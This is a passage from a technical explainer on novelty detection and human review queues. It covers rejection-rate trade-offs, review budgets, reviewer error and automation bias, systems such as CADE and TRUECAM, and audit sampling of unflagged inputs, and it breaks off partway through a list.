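*Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on internet traffic by varying the *rejection rate*, the share of all inputs that the detector sets aside. The paper's first classifier sorted traffic into benign and malicious, and the unknown inputs came from a separate collection of malware. The paper compared ODIN, which uses an adjusted top probability, with GradBP, which measures how strongly an input would change the network's weights if training continued on it.

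| Rejection rate | ODIN, unknowns caught | ODIN, false alarms | GradBP, unknowns caught | GradBP, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 18% | 82% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 41% | 98% | 33% |

The increase from 10% to 30% more than doubled the share of unknowns that each detector caught. The further increase to 50% raised ODIN's share by only nine percentage points and its false alarm rate by 23 points. Misses were also serious here, because the classifier labelled as benign nearly all the malware that ODIN missed.

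Setting aside 30% of the traffic looks worthwhile in this test because unknown inputs were common. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the test inputs were unknown. For ODIN, each extra unknown caught by moving from the 10% setting to the 30% setting required setting aside only two or three more inputs. With the same miss and false alarm rates on 100,000 inputs of which 100 are unknown, the first setting would find 31 unknowns among about 3,000 flagged inputs, and the second would find 66 among about 18,000. Reviewers would have to check about 430 more inputs for each of the 35 extra unknowns.

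Which detector did better also depended on the rejection rate and the task. At a 10% rejection rate, ODIN and GradBP performed nearly identically, but at 30% GradBP was clearly ahead. In a second test, where the known classes were eight types of ordinary traffic, ODIN caught 70% of unknowns at a 30% rejection rate, while GradBP caught 59%. A developer therefore has to compare detectors at the rejection rate that the reviewers can handle.

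### Reviewing the highest scores first

Many operators employ a fixed number of reviewers, so the reviewers' time determines the size of the queue. The *review budget* is the number of inputs they have time to check. The system ranks the day's inputs by novelty score, with no need for a fixed threshold, and the reviewers work down from the top until their time runs out.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) proved in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when two agents, such as a person and a model, can each take only a fixed share of the cases, the best policy gives the person the cases where the person's expected accuracy exceeds the model's by the largest margin. If reviewers always recognise an unknown input, and finding unknowns is the only aim, that margin is the probability that the input is unknown. Reviewing the inputs with the highest scores first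 is then optimal, as long as this probability rises with the score.

On an ordinary day, a budget of 1,000 reviews covers the inputs that the example system scores at 2.34 or higher, and 37 of them are unknowns. A new product, disease or application could make 2,000 of the day's 100,000 inputs unknown.

| | Ordinary day, 100 unknown | Burst, 2,000 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 2.34: reviews needed | 1,000 | 1,679 |
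| Fixed threshold of 2.34: unknowns found | 37 | 734 |
| Fixed budget of 1,000: lowest score reviewed | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Fixed budget of 1,000: unknowns found | 37 | 547 |

The fixed budget keeps the workload constant, but the share of unknowns it catches drops from 37% to 27% on the day with the most unknowns. The queue has the same number of places for more unknowns, so the effective threshold rises. The cost rule would lower it instead. If a miss counts as much as 100 reviews and the base rate is 2%, the best threshold is about 0.65, which would send about 27,000 inputs to review.

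No operator will hire that many people for a day, but extra reviewing time is much more useful during a burst. One more review after the first 1,000 would have about a 1 in 70 chance of finding an unknown input on an ordinary day, compared with about 1 in 3 during the burst.

However, treating every miss as equally harmful probably overstates how much review is needed. If the 2,000 inputs all belong to one new class, the first few dozen that reviewers recognise may be enough to identify it, and the rest can wait until the developer has added the class. This doesn't work if the inputs are many unrelated unknowns. A flood of odd inputs, accidental or deliberate, can also use up the review capacity and keep more important cases out of the queue.

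Ranking a whole day's inputs also means waiting until the day is over. If decisions can't wait that long, a reviewer who becomes free can take the highest-scoring case in the queue. A case with a middling score may then wait for hours while reviewers take newer cases with higher scores, so the operator needs a rule for cases that nobody reaches.

### Backlogs and workload limits

The cost rule assigns every review the same cost, but the actual cost is higher when other reviews are already waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models this problem for social media platforms, where the numbers of posts and available moderators change over time and a backlog delays every review.

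Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derived a rule that sends a case to an expert only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes for later cases. Like the simple rule, it assumes that the experts are always right. In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, each waiting case costs 0.03 per time step, and the experts finish a case in 35% of time steps.

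With these figures, and if no more cases are due to arrive, it is worth sending a case to an empty queue when its chance of being wrong exceeds 31%. With four cases already waiting, the threshold is 65%. The threshold is higher still if more cases are coming, because each review delays those as well. The system therefore becomes more selective as the queue fills, and it sends nothing when the queue is full.

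Saketos and colleagues tested the rule on language models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. When experts worked more slowly than cases arrived, taking the queue into account generally reduced the total cost by a wide margin. When experts could finish each case before the next one arrived, there was no queue and the advantage disappeared. The cases were doubtful answers rather than unknown inputs, but the same reasoning applies to a novelty score converted into a probability. Like a fixed budget, the rule makes the system accept more unknown inputs without review during a burst, because of the backlog.

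Choosing who reviews each case is another way to make better use of limited review time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) studied applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications, with its threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5% or 15%. About 11% of the flagged applications were fraudulent at the 5% setting and about 6% at the 15% setting, so the low base rate meant that most of this queue was false alarms too.

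Their method has three steps:

1. One model estimates how likely the classifier is to be right about each flagged application.
2. A second model estimates how likely each of nine analysts is to be right about it, based on their past decisions.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of applications at once to keep the expected cost of errors low, without exceeding any analyst's limit for that period.

The review limits apply to each batch because reviewers can't use next week's spare time to clear today's queue. A workload that balances over a month may not balance every day, and a monthly average would hide the shortage during a burst.

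A missed fraud counted as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.057. The weighted error was 3.4 per 100 alerts at the 5% setting, compared with 4.0 when the same team received cases at random. At the 15% setting, it was 3.19, compared with 3.5. In one of the six scenarios tested, the method did no better than random assignment. The analysts were simulated, with error rates that depended on each application's features, so the gain with real staff could be larger or smaller. Fraud is also a known class with past examples, but an operator has no record of how well each reviewer recognises previously unseen diseases.

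Better assignment doesn't recover fraud that the alert model failed to flag. In the example system at 1% false alarms, 63 of the 100 unknown inputs never reach the queue, so even perfect assignment could improve decisions about only the other 37.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets both a lower and an upper limit on a person's total workload, and lets the expected quality of their decisions change as the work accumulates.

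### Detecting a rise in unknown inputs

An operator may want to know whether unknown inputs have become more common, even if the system can't tell which inputs are unknown. Finding this out takes far fewer reviews than identifying each unknown input, because random differences between individual scores largely average out over a large group.

In the example, about 114 inputs score above 3.09 on an ordinary day. If inputs arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 11. With 2,000 unknown inputs the count would be about 374, and with 500 it would be about 168, which is five standard deviations above normal. The system can therefore raise an alarm from the count alone, before anyone has reviewed a case. A rise from 100 unknowns to 200 would add only about 14 to the count, too little to notice in one day.

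Reviewing just the 100 highest-scoring inputs can then confirm the alarm. About 13 of them are unknown on an ordinary day, compared with about 89 on the day with 2,000 unknowns. One reviewer could check all 100 in a little over eight hours and would clearly see the difference.

Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on images in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (2021). In each test, a network trained on the thousand ImageNet classes received a sequence of 4,000 images. In the first 2,000, 1% came from unknown classes. In the second 2,000, the share rose to a fixed level between 2% and 25%. They ran 10,000 tests for each level. The detectors usually examined 100 images at a time and had to find the change from the scores without labels.

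The simplest detector raised an alarm when the average top probability in a window fell. A better one compared the whole distribution of scores in the window with a reference distribution from known data. It summarised each by a mean and a standard deviation and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$D = \ln\frac{s_0}{s_w} + \frac{s_w^2 + (\mu_w - \mu_0)^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

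Here $\mu_w$ and $s_w$ are the mean and standard deviation in the window, and $\mu_0$ and $s_0$ are the reference values. If the reference mean is 0 and the reference standard deviation is 1, a window with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.2 has a divergence of 0.038. If the window's mean also rises to 0.3, the divergence is 0.083. A few unknown inputs can widen the spread of scores before they move the mean much, which may be why this detector did far better than the simplest one.

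Larger windows made detection more accurate but slower, since the system has to wait for the window to fill. With windows of only 20 or 25 images, comparing top probabilities became noticeably less effective than comparing scores from a model designed for unknown classes. When Jafarzadeh and colleagues set the threshold strictly enough to prevent all false detections, even the best method missed the change in 5.68% of tests. Some unknown images had nearly the same features as known ones, so adding them hardly changed the distribution.

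These tests used the same kind of known images throughout. In practice the known images may change too, and reviewers can't tell from the scores alone whether known or unknown inputs caused a rise in high scores. If new lighting raised every known score in the example by 0.3, the count above 3.09 would rise from 114 to about 277, roughly the count that 1,300 unknown inputs would produce. Reviewing the inputs with the 100 highest scores would reveal the cause, because most of them would still be known.

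Monitoring a window also doesn't help detect the first patient with a new disease. One unusual scan among 100,000 barely changes the distribution, so the system can find it only from that scan's own score.

### Measures for a detector with a strict threshold

Neither the AUROC nor the miss rate at 5% false alarms measures how well a detector performs at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The AUROC averages the share of unknowns caught over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up one thousandth of that range, so performance there can change the AUROC by at most 0.001.

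A second detector gives known inputs the same scores as the example detector, but its scores for unknown inputs have a mean of 1.82 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Example detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| Unknowns found at 5% false alarms, of 100 | 64 | 64 |
| Unknowns found at 1% false alarms, of 100 | 37 | 16 |
| Unknowns found at 0.1% false alarms, of 100 | 14 | fewer than 1 |

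The second detector has the higher AUROC and the same miss rate as the first at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At 0.1% it is useless, because it gives moderately high scores to almost every unknown input and very high scores to hardly any. A team with two reviewers needs the first detector but would choose the second if it relied on the usual measures.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise researchers to choose one threshold, using either known inputs or separate unknown ones, and to report both error rates at that threshold for every test collection. They also propose a summary measure that rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, then averages both error rates over all thresholds. For three simulated detectors with the same AUROC of 0.955, this measure ranged from 0.19 to 0.43, where lower is better. It shows how much a small change in threshold would matter, but it too covers many thresholds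 that no operator would use, and it treats false alarms and misses as equally bad.

For a system that will run at 0.1% false alarms, the most informative figure is the miss rate at 0.1% false alarms. Before hiring reviewers, an operator can combine it with the number of inputs a day and several plausible base rates to calculate the length of the queue, the share of flagged cases that are unknown, and the number of reviews for each unknown found. The share of flagged cases that are unknown in a published test is a poor estimate of the share in operation, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of unknown inputs than a working system receives.

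Setting a strict threshold and measuring performance at it both take a lot of known data. With 100,000 known images, the measured false alarm rate at this setting is typically off by about a tenth of its true value. Known inputs are usually plentiful in a working system, so an operator can often collect that many in a few days, but someone has to make sure that they contain hardly any unknowns. If 100 unlabelled unknowns were among the 100,000 inputs, about 14 of them would score above the threshold at this setting, in addition to the 100 known inputs that do.

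## How people handle the cases they are sent

The counts of unknowns found so far are accurate only if reviewers recognise every unknown input in the queue. In practice, reviewers miss some. They may see dozens of false alarms in a row, and an unknown input can look like an odd example of a known class.

### The reviewer as a second detector

A reviewer has a miss rate and a false alarm rate, just as the novelty score does. Write $\beta$ for the detector's miss rate, as before, and $\rho$ for the share of flagged unknowns that reviewers recognise. The whole system then catches this share of all unknown inputs:

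$$(1-\beta)\,\rho$$

In the example with 100,000 inputs a day and a 1% false alarm rate, the detector flags 37 of the 100 unknowns. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of these and mistake 2% of the flagged known inputs for something new.

| Stage | Unknown inputs | Known inputs | Share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged | 37 | 999 | 3.6% |
| Called new by a reviewer | 26 | 20 | 57% |

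More than half of the cases still marked unknown after human review are real unknowns, but the system missed 74 of the 100 that were present. The threshold failed to flag 63, and reviewers missed another 11.

Lowering the threshold helps only if reviewers stay as accurate when the queue is longer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flags 64 unknowns, and reviewers who still recognise 70% of them would catch 45. If their recognition rate fell to 40%, they would catch 26, the same number as before, after about 4,000 extra reviews.

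Imperfect reviewers also change the cost rule. A review now prevents a miss with probability $p\rho$ instead of $p$, so flagging is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{r}{\rho\, m}$$

If a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, a recognition rate of 70% raises the best threshold in the example from 2.16 to 2.34 and shortens the queue from about 1,600 cases to about 1,000.

An operator should measure $\rho$ on flagged unknowns and choose them carefully, because reviewers already know many things that aren't on the classifier's list. Anyone can see that a raccoon isn't a dog, so a test with raccoons would give a recognition rate near 100%. The rate is probably much lower for a disease that no doctor has described, since it is new to the reviewer as well.

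### Rare targets and long runs of false alarms

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

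The effect also appears in trained specialists. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Unknowns make up 3.6% of the example queue at a 1% false alarm rate and 1.3% at 5%. Both shares are in the range where searchers did badly. However, none of these experiments involved inputs flagged by a novelty score. Flagged unknowns could be harder to recognise, because nobody can tell the reviewer what to look for, or easier, because the reviewer has been warned about each one.

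Much of what researchers know about how people handle false alarms comes from security operations centres, where analysts check alarms raised by software that monitors an organisation's computers. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. They confirmed that false alarms were very common and that people had to check them by hand. They attributed most false alarms to "benign triggers", real events with a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual program. In a novelty detector, the nearest equivalent is a known class that looks different. The study recorded opinions, so it doesn't show how many real attacks the analysts missed.

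Security systems can produce more alerts than people could read. Yang (2024) reports 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022 at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, and 227 reports of true attacks over the two decades to 2022. If the attacks were spread evenly over that period, there were about two million alerts for each one. The 115 million is therefore the number of alerts fed into analysts' tools, not the number sent to analysts to review.

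For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each one indicated a security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. If reviewers of unknown inputs are similar, their verdicts can be trusted more than their written reasons.

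An overall accuracy of 83% can't be used as $\rho$ because it combines answers on known cases with answers on unknown ones. In a queue where 3.6% of cases are unknown, a reviewer who calls every case known is right 96% of the time but catches none of the unknowns. The operator has to count the unknowns separately, and may have too few confirmed unknowns to do so.

One remedy is to add test cases with known answers to the queue. If reviewers recognise 70 out of 100 such cases, their true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Adding five a day would produce that estimate in three weeks and take each day's team less than half an hour. Test cases may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped searchers keep finding rare targets afterwards. The practice seems to work by making people more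 willing to say "yes", so it would probably increase reviewers' false alarms too.

### Telling reviewers that the classifier deferred

When a system sends someone a case, it can show them that the classifier deferred, what the classifier guessed, both, or neither. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested all four options on photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The classifier judged whether each photograph contained an animal, and deferred when its score fell in a range where people tended to do better.

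Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online, and each judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each condition. The classifier's guess was right for exactly half of the photographs. The last two figures in the table follow from the averages they published.

| Shown with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A notice that the classifier deferred | 61.9% |
| The classifier's guess | about 56.5% |
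| Both | about 59% |

The notice helped, perhaps because people concentrated harder on a photograph they expected to be difficult. The guess did harm. A correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points compared with showing nothing, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%. People were more likely to follow the guess when they were unsure of their own answer.

Bondi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to overlap between human and machine errors. On photographs the classifier got right, people who had not seen its guess already gave the same answer 70% of the time, so there was little room for the guess to help. On photographs it got wrong, they gave the same answer only 45% of the time, so the guess could mislead more people.

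These photographs were difficult examples of known classes. For an unknown input the classifier's guess is always wrong, so the result for wrong guesses is more relevant. Showing a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points and showing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7, so showing guesses raises average accuracy when more than 63% of them are right. The classifier may well exceed that rate in a queue that is 96% false alarms, because it can label many of those known inputs correctly. An operator who looks only at average accuracy could then easily decide to show the guesses, even though reviewers would miss more of the unknowns.

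A later experiment found that the notice can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real hospital patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which are treated differently.

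Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw a prediction for each of the three conditions. For the other group, the system hid the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. The table covers only conditions where the system had identified a potentially harmful prediction.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions hidden |
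|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. They may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each had first ticked a box confirming that the condition could be present or absent. Alternatively, the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily.

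Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory because the experienced group also included more physicians and older people. Clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness could also account for part of the rise.

The Serengeti system deferred on a whole photograph, whereas the hospital system deferred on one condition and showed predictions for the others. This difference may explain why the same kind of notice helped in only one of the experiments. A novelty flag usually applies to the whole input, as in the Serengeti system. A system that checks a scan for several diseases at once is closer to the hospital system, and its users could mistake a blank beside one disease for a negative result.

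### What else to put on the screen

Both experiments suggest asking the reviewer for a first answer before showing the classifier's guess. The reviewer can then change the answer if the guess helps. Neither experiment tested this order, and it takes longer, but it lets the operator record how often the guess changes the reviewer's answer and in which direction.

A prototype has no image of its own, so the system would represent the nearest one with the training image closest to it. That image usually comes from the class the classifier guessed, so it suggests that class to the reviewer, just as stating the guess would. Showing the closest images from two or three classes side by side lets the reviewer compare them instead of accepting a single suggestion.

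The ensemble members' predictions help a reviewer when they differ, as they did for the gamma-ray burst in the astronomy study. When they agree on a wrong class, as they did for the blazar, showing them might lead the reviewer to close the case.

A reviewer should also know why the system flagged the input. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that interpretable alarms in security tools would reduce burnout and improve analysts' decisions.

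A reviewer can often see what is odd in an image. A malware file or network traffic record may have a thousand features, and the reviewer needs help finding the few that matter.

### CADE: ranking and explaining unfamiliar malware

Antivirus companies sort malicious programs into families with shared code and behaviour, and new families keep appearing. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that looks for samples from families the classifier has never seen, ranks them for an analyst, and lists the features that set each one apart.

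It first trains a network to compress each sample into a short embedding, seven numbers in the case of Android malware. One part of the training objective requires that a second network can rebuild the sample from those numbers. Another part pulls samples of the same family together and pushes different families apart. CADE then computes a prototype for each family and compares a new sample's distance $d_i$ with the usual distances in family $i$:

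$$A_i = \frac{\lvert d_i - \tilde d_i\rvert}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

Here $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance of the family's training samples from their prototype, and $\text{MAD}_i$ measures how far those distances typically lie from the median. CADE flags a sample if $A_i$ exceeds 3.5 for every family. If a family has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, a sample at a distance of 4 from its prototype has $A_i = 4$ and counts as an outlier for that family.

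The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so a sample at a distance of 0.2 also counts as an outlier, with a value of 3.6, even though it is closer to the prototype than most of the family. Analysts probably lose little time to this, because CADE ranks flagged samples by their distance to the nearest prototype, which puts such a sample at the bottom of the list.

CADE explains a flag by taking the training sample closest to the nearest prototype and copying some of its feature values into the flagged sample. It searches for a small set of features that brings the flagged sample as close as possible to the prototype. For the Android family FakeDoc, it selected about 45 of 1,340 features on average, and replacing them reduced the average distance from 5.4 to 0.07. An explanation method that looked for features to move the sample across the detector's threshold reduced the distance only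 to 4.0.

In one FakeDoc sample, many of the selected features were permissions to read, write and send text messages. The nearest known family was GingerMaster. According to outside reports, FakeDoc differs from GingerMaster by signing victims up for paid services by text message, so these features would have given an analyst a useful lead. The explanations were less complete on network traffic. Replacing the selected features, about a fifth of the total, reduced the distance from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4% of the altered samples were then accepted as known.

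Yang and colleagues tested CADE's detection by leaving out one class at a time. On the Android data, it caught an average of 96% of the samples from the missing family, and 96% of the samples on the analyst's list were from that family. On network traffic, these figures were 93% and 98%. The same network did much worse without the term that separates the known classes. On the Android data, only 63% of its list was from the missing family.

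The lists contained so few false alarms partly because unknown samples were common. In the network test, the missing attack made up roughly 30% to 70% of the test data, depending on which attack it was. If a third of the inputs are unknown, a system that catches 93% of them and produces a list that is 98% unknown has a false alarm rate of about 0.9%. With the same error rates, if only 0.1% of the inputs were unknown, about 9% of the list would be unknown.

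A larger test used 20,613 Windows malware samples from the security company Blue Hexagon. CADE learned the most common families from several months of data and then looked for new families in the following month's data.

| Known families | Unknown samples missed | Share of flagged samples that were unknown | New families detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 96% | 161 of 165 |
| 10 | 6% | 96% | 153 of 160 |
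| 15 | 20% | 95% | 140 of 155 |

The miss rate rose tenfold as the number of known families went from 5 to 15. Most of the false alarms were new variants of known families, and some of these variants were further from the prototypes than the new families were. An analyst might want to see those variants anyway.

In all of these tests, a simulated analyst rather than a person worked down the list of flagged samples and always learned the true family, which amounts to setting $\rho$ to 1. Blue Hexagon's staff had labelled the families and suggested two difficult ones to include. The tests didn't measure whether CADE's explanations make analysts faster or more accurate.

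The single ranked list could also waste an analyst's time. If 300 samples come from one new family, they may fill the top of the list and push the only sample from another family far down. Yang and colleagues suggest grouping similar samples and inspecting a few from each group.

Other researchers have since developed different kinds of explanation. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) mentions two. Dream explains changes in Android malware through behavioural concepts, and another method compares readable rules learned from original and altered samples of six families. A behaviour such as "sends text messages" is probably quicker to check than 45 features.

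### TRUECAM: handing back cancer slides

TRUECAM does a similar job for pathologists, who diagnose cancer from images of thin tissue slices. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it around classifiers that distinguish two types of lung cancer. It can return a case to the pathologist for either of two reasons.

TRUECAM sends a slide for human review for two reasons. The first is that the slide may not show lung cancer at all. To check this, TRUECAM divides the slide into small tiles and classifies them with SNGP, the method that preserves distances between inputs. It discards tiles that help with neither diagnosis, then averages the highest class probability of each remaining tile and subtracts that average from one to get the novelty score. The second reason is doubt between the two diagnoses. A conformal method, related to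 the p-values used for thresholds, gives each patient a set of plausible labels, and if the set contains both cancers, a pathologist has to decide.

To test the novelty score, Zhang and colleagues mixed in slides from 631 patients with other cancers, such as bladder and eye tumours. The score identified these patients with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the original classifier's top probability. At a threshold where 95% of the flagged patients had another cancer, TRUECAM missed 7% of the patients with other cancers.

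Reducing the misses to 1% meant flagging 39% of the lung cancer patients. At that setting, if a laboratory received 1,000 lung cases and 10 others by mistake, pathologists would have to review about 400 cases to find the 10. Bladder tissue seems easy for a pathologist to recognise, so $\rho$ may be close to 1 here, and the drawback is almost entirely the extra work from false alarms.

The workload was much smaller for doubtful diagnoses. With a target of 95% correct coverage, TRUECAM handed back about 15 patients for human review, and wrong diagnoses fell from 14 with the original classifier to fewer than 4. Some of that improvement came from better classification rather than the handovers.

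The two checks depend on each other. The conformal guarantee assumes that the correct label is one of the two cancers. When half of the patients had a different cancer and TRUECAM's novelty check was off, the label sets contained the correct label for only 48% of patients, because neither label was correct for that half. TRUECAM compensates for unknown slides that the novelty check misses by giving more patients both labels, so a rise in unknown inputs also lengthens the queue of doubtful diagnoses.

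The error rates cover only patients who received a single diagnosis from the classifier, so they exclude mistakes that pathologists might make on the cases handed back to them.

### Handing back single findings on chest X-rays

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a classifier that checks chest X-rays for four findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation, where something other than air fills part of a lung. The classifier computes the entropy of its yes-or-no prediction for each finding and leaves the finding to a radiologist if the entropy is too high.

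A threshold of 0.58 hands back predictions between about 27% and 73%, and a threshold of 0.69 only those between about 46% and 54%.

According to Yesil, when the classifier handed back 30% of its predictions on one large public collection, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without a finding, rose by 0.07 to 0.09. This cut the balanced error by 25% to 36%. A summary of a revised manuscript from June, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), reports gains of 0.04 to 0.09 on 11,212 images from that collection, and improvements on two other collections.

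An earlier version had more mixed results. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, measured how well the classifier ranked patients before and after rejection. On the same collection, the AUROC improved for an enlarged heart but fell for the other three findings. For consolidation, it fell from 0.733 to 0.680, even though the system had set aside 43% of those predictions. Part of this decline is to be expected, because rejection removes the middle of the ranking and the errors that remain are confident ones.

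The accuracy gains apply only to the predictions the classifier keeps. The benefit to patients depends on how radiologists read the 30% it defers, but the tests used labelled public images and involved no radiologists. The design also closely resembles the one that led clinicians to miss needed treatments, since radiologists would see predictions for some findings and deferrals for others. A hospital that wants to use it should measure how often radiologists miss deferred findings before counting the lower error rate as a gain.

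This system also doesn't detect unknown inputs. If an unfamiliar disease produces a confident "no" for all four findings, the system sends nothing to the radiologist.

### A language model as the first reviewer

An operator could have a language model that reads images or files check the queue before people do. The model would dismiss the cases it considers known and pass on the rest. Adding this step puts another factor into the product. If the model passes on a share $\lambda$ of the flagged unknowns, the system catches

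$$(1-\beta)\,\lambda\,\rho$$

If the model correctly dismisses 80% of the known inputs in the example queue and wrongly dismisses 10% of the unknown ones, it saves reviewers about 67 hours a day, assuming each review takes five minutes.

| | Cases for people | Share unknown | Unknowns caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, people only | 1,036 | 3.6% | 26 |
| 1% false alarms, model first | 233 | 14% | 23 |
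| 5% false alarms, model first | 1,057 | 5.4% | 40 |

The setup in the second row saves most of the review work but loses three unknowns. In the third row, the saved time allows a lower threshold, so people review about as many cases as before and catch 40 unknowns instead of 26. People might also miss fewer unknowns when the queue contains a higher share of them, but the table leaves out this effect by keeping $\rho$ at 70%.

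The 80% and 10% figures are invented, and the benefit depends heavily on the second. If the model dismissed half of the unknowns, the setup in the third row would catch only 22, fewer than people alone. The model is most likely to err on near unknowns, because a model trained on a lot of text about known diseases may find a plausible known explanation for a new one. An operator can measure $\lambda$ by running the model on the test cases used to check the human reviewers, and by having people review a random sample of the cases it dismisses.

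The model's written reasons, like the classifier's guess, could sway an unsure reviewer. A fluent paragraph on why a scan probably shows a known disease could have at least as much influence as a single label did in the Serengeti experiment. Until someone tests this on the reviewers in question, it is safer to use the model to decide which cases they see and to hide its reasons until they have answered.

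## Adjusting the detector with reviewers' answers

Besides settling individual cases, the system can use reviewers' answers to move its threshold, correct its scores or learn a new class. But these answers come from a biased sample. Reviewers who see only flagged inputs can count false alarms but not misses. If they confirm 37 unknowns, they can't tell whether the detector caught 37 of 37 or 37 of 100.

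### Auditing the inputs that nobody flagged

To measure misses, reviewers also have to check an audit sample, a small random share of the unflagged inputs. Suppose a clinic's reviewers find 60 unknown scans among the flagged ones in a month. They also check 100 of the 1,000 unflagged scans and find 4 unknowns. The audit covered a tenth of the unflagged scans, so the detector missed an estimated 40 unknowns in total. Adding the 60 it flagged gives about 100 unknowns, for an estimated miss rate of 40%. Counting only the scans the reviewers saw would give 4 misses out of 64 unknowns, or 6%.

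If reviewers check each unflagged input with probability $p$, find $c$ misses that way, and find $a$ unknowns among the flagged inputs, the estimated miss rate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{c/p}{a + c/p}$$

Each miss has a probability $p$ of entering the audit and counts as $1/p$ when it does, so it counts as one on average, and the estimated number of misses is unbiased. The miss rate is a ratio that uses this estimate, so it is only approximately unbiased when the audit finds few misses.

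*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty of such estimates, for software that searches medical records for patients with a given condition. Reviewers read the records of every patient the software picks out and a random sample of the rest. Applied to the clinic's figures, the formulas give a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of 21% to 62%. This is enough to show that 6% is wrong, but the interval is wide because it is based on only four misses.

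When unknowns are rare, an audit takes many reviews to find the ones the detector missed. In the example with 100,000 inputs a day and a 1% false alarm rate, the detector misses 63 of the 100 unknowns. Auditing 1% of the unflagged inputs adds 990 reviews a day, which nearly doubles the reviewers' work, and on more than half of all days the audit finds no missed unknowns. Such a day is weak evidence that the detector missed few, since the audit could also find none if the detector had missed as many as 300. After a month, the audit will have found about 19 misses, and the estimated miss rate will usually fall between 48% and 71%.

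Reviewers can estimate misses more precisely with the same number of reviews by checking a larger share of the inputs just below the threshold. In the example, scores between 1 and 2.33 account for 15% of the unflagged inputs but 75% of the misses. Auditing 2.8% of that band and 0.7% of the rest reduces the standard error by about a fifth. Auditing 5% of the band and 0.3% of the rest would eliminate this gain, because each miss found outside the band would then count as 333 in the estimate. Tang and colleagues likewise found in simulations that concentrating reviews helped when misses clustered at certain risk levels and did little when the risk score predicted misses poorly.

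### Relaxing the threshold only when the evidence allows it

An operator can also let the audit control the threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, designed a system that starts with people reviewing everything and sends them less as evidence accumulates. The operator chooses a target for the miss rate, such as 5%. The system then works as follows:

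1. It sets the threshold so low that it flags every input.
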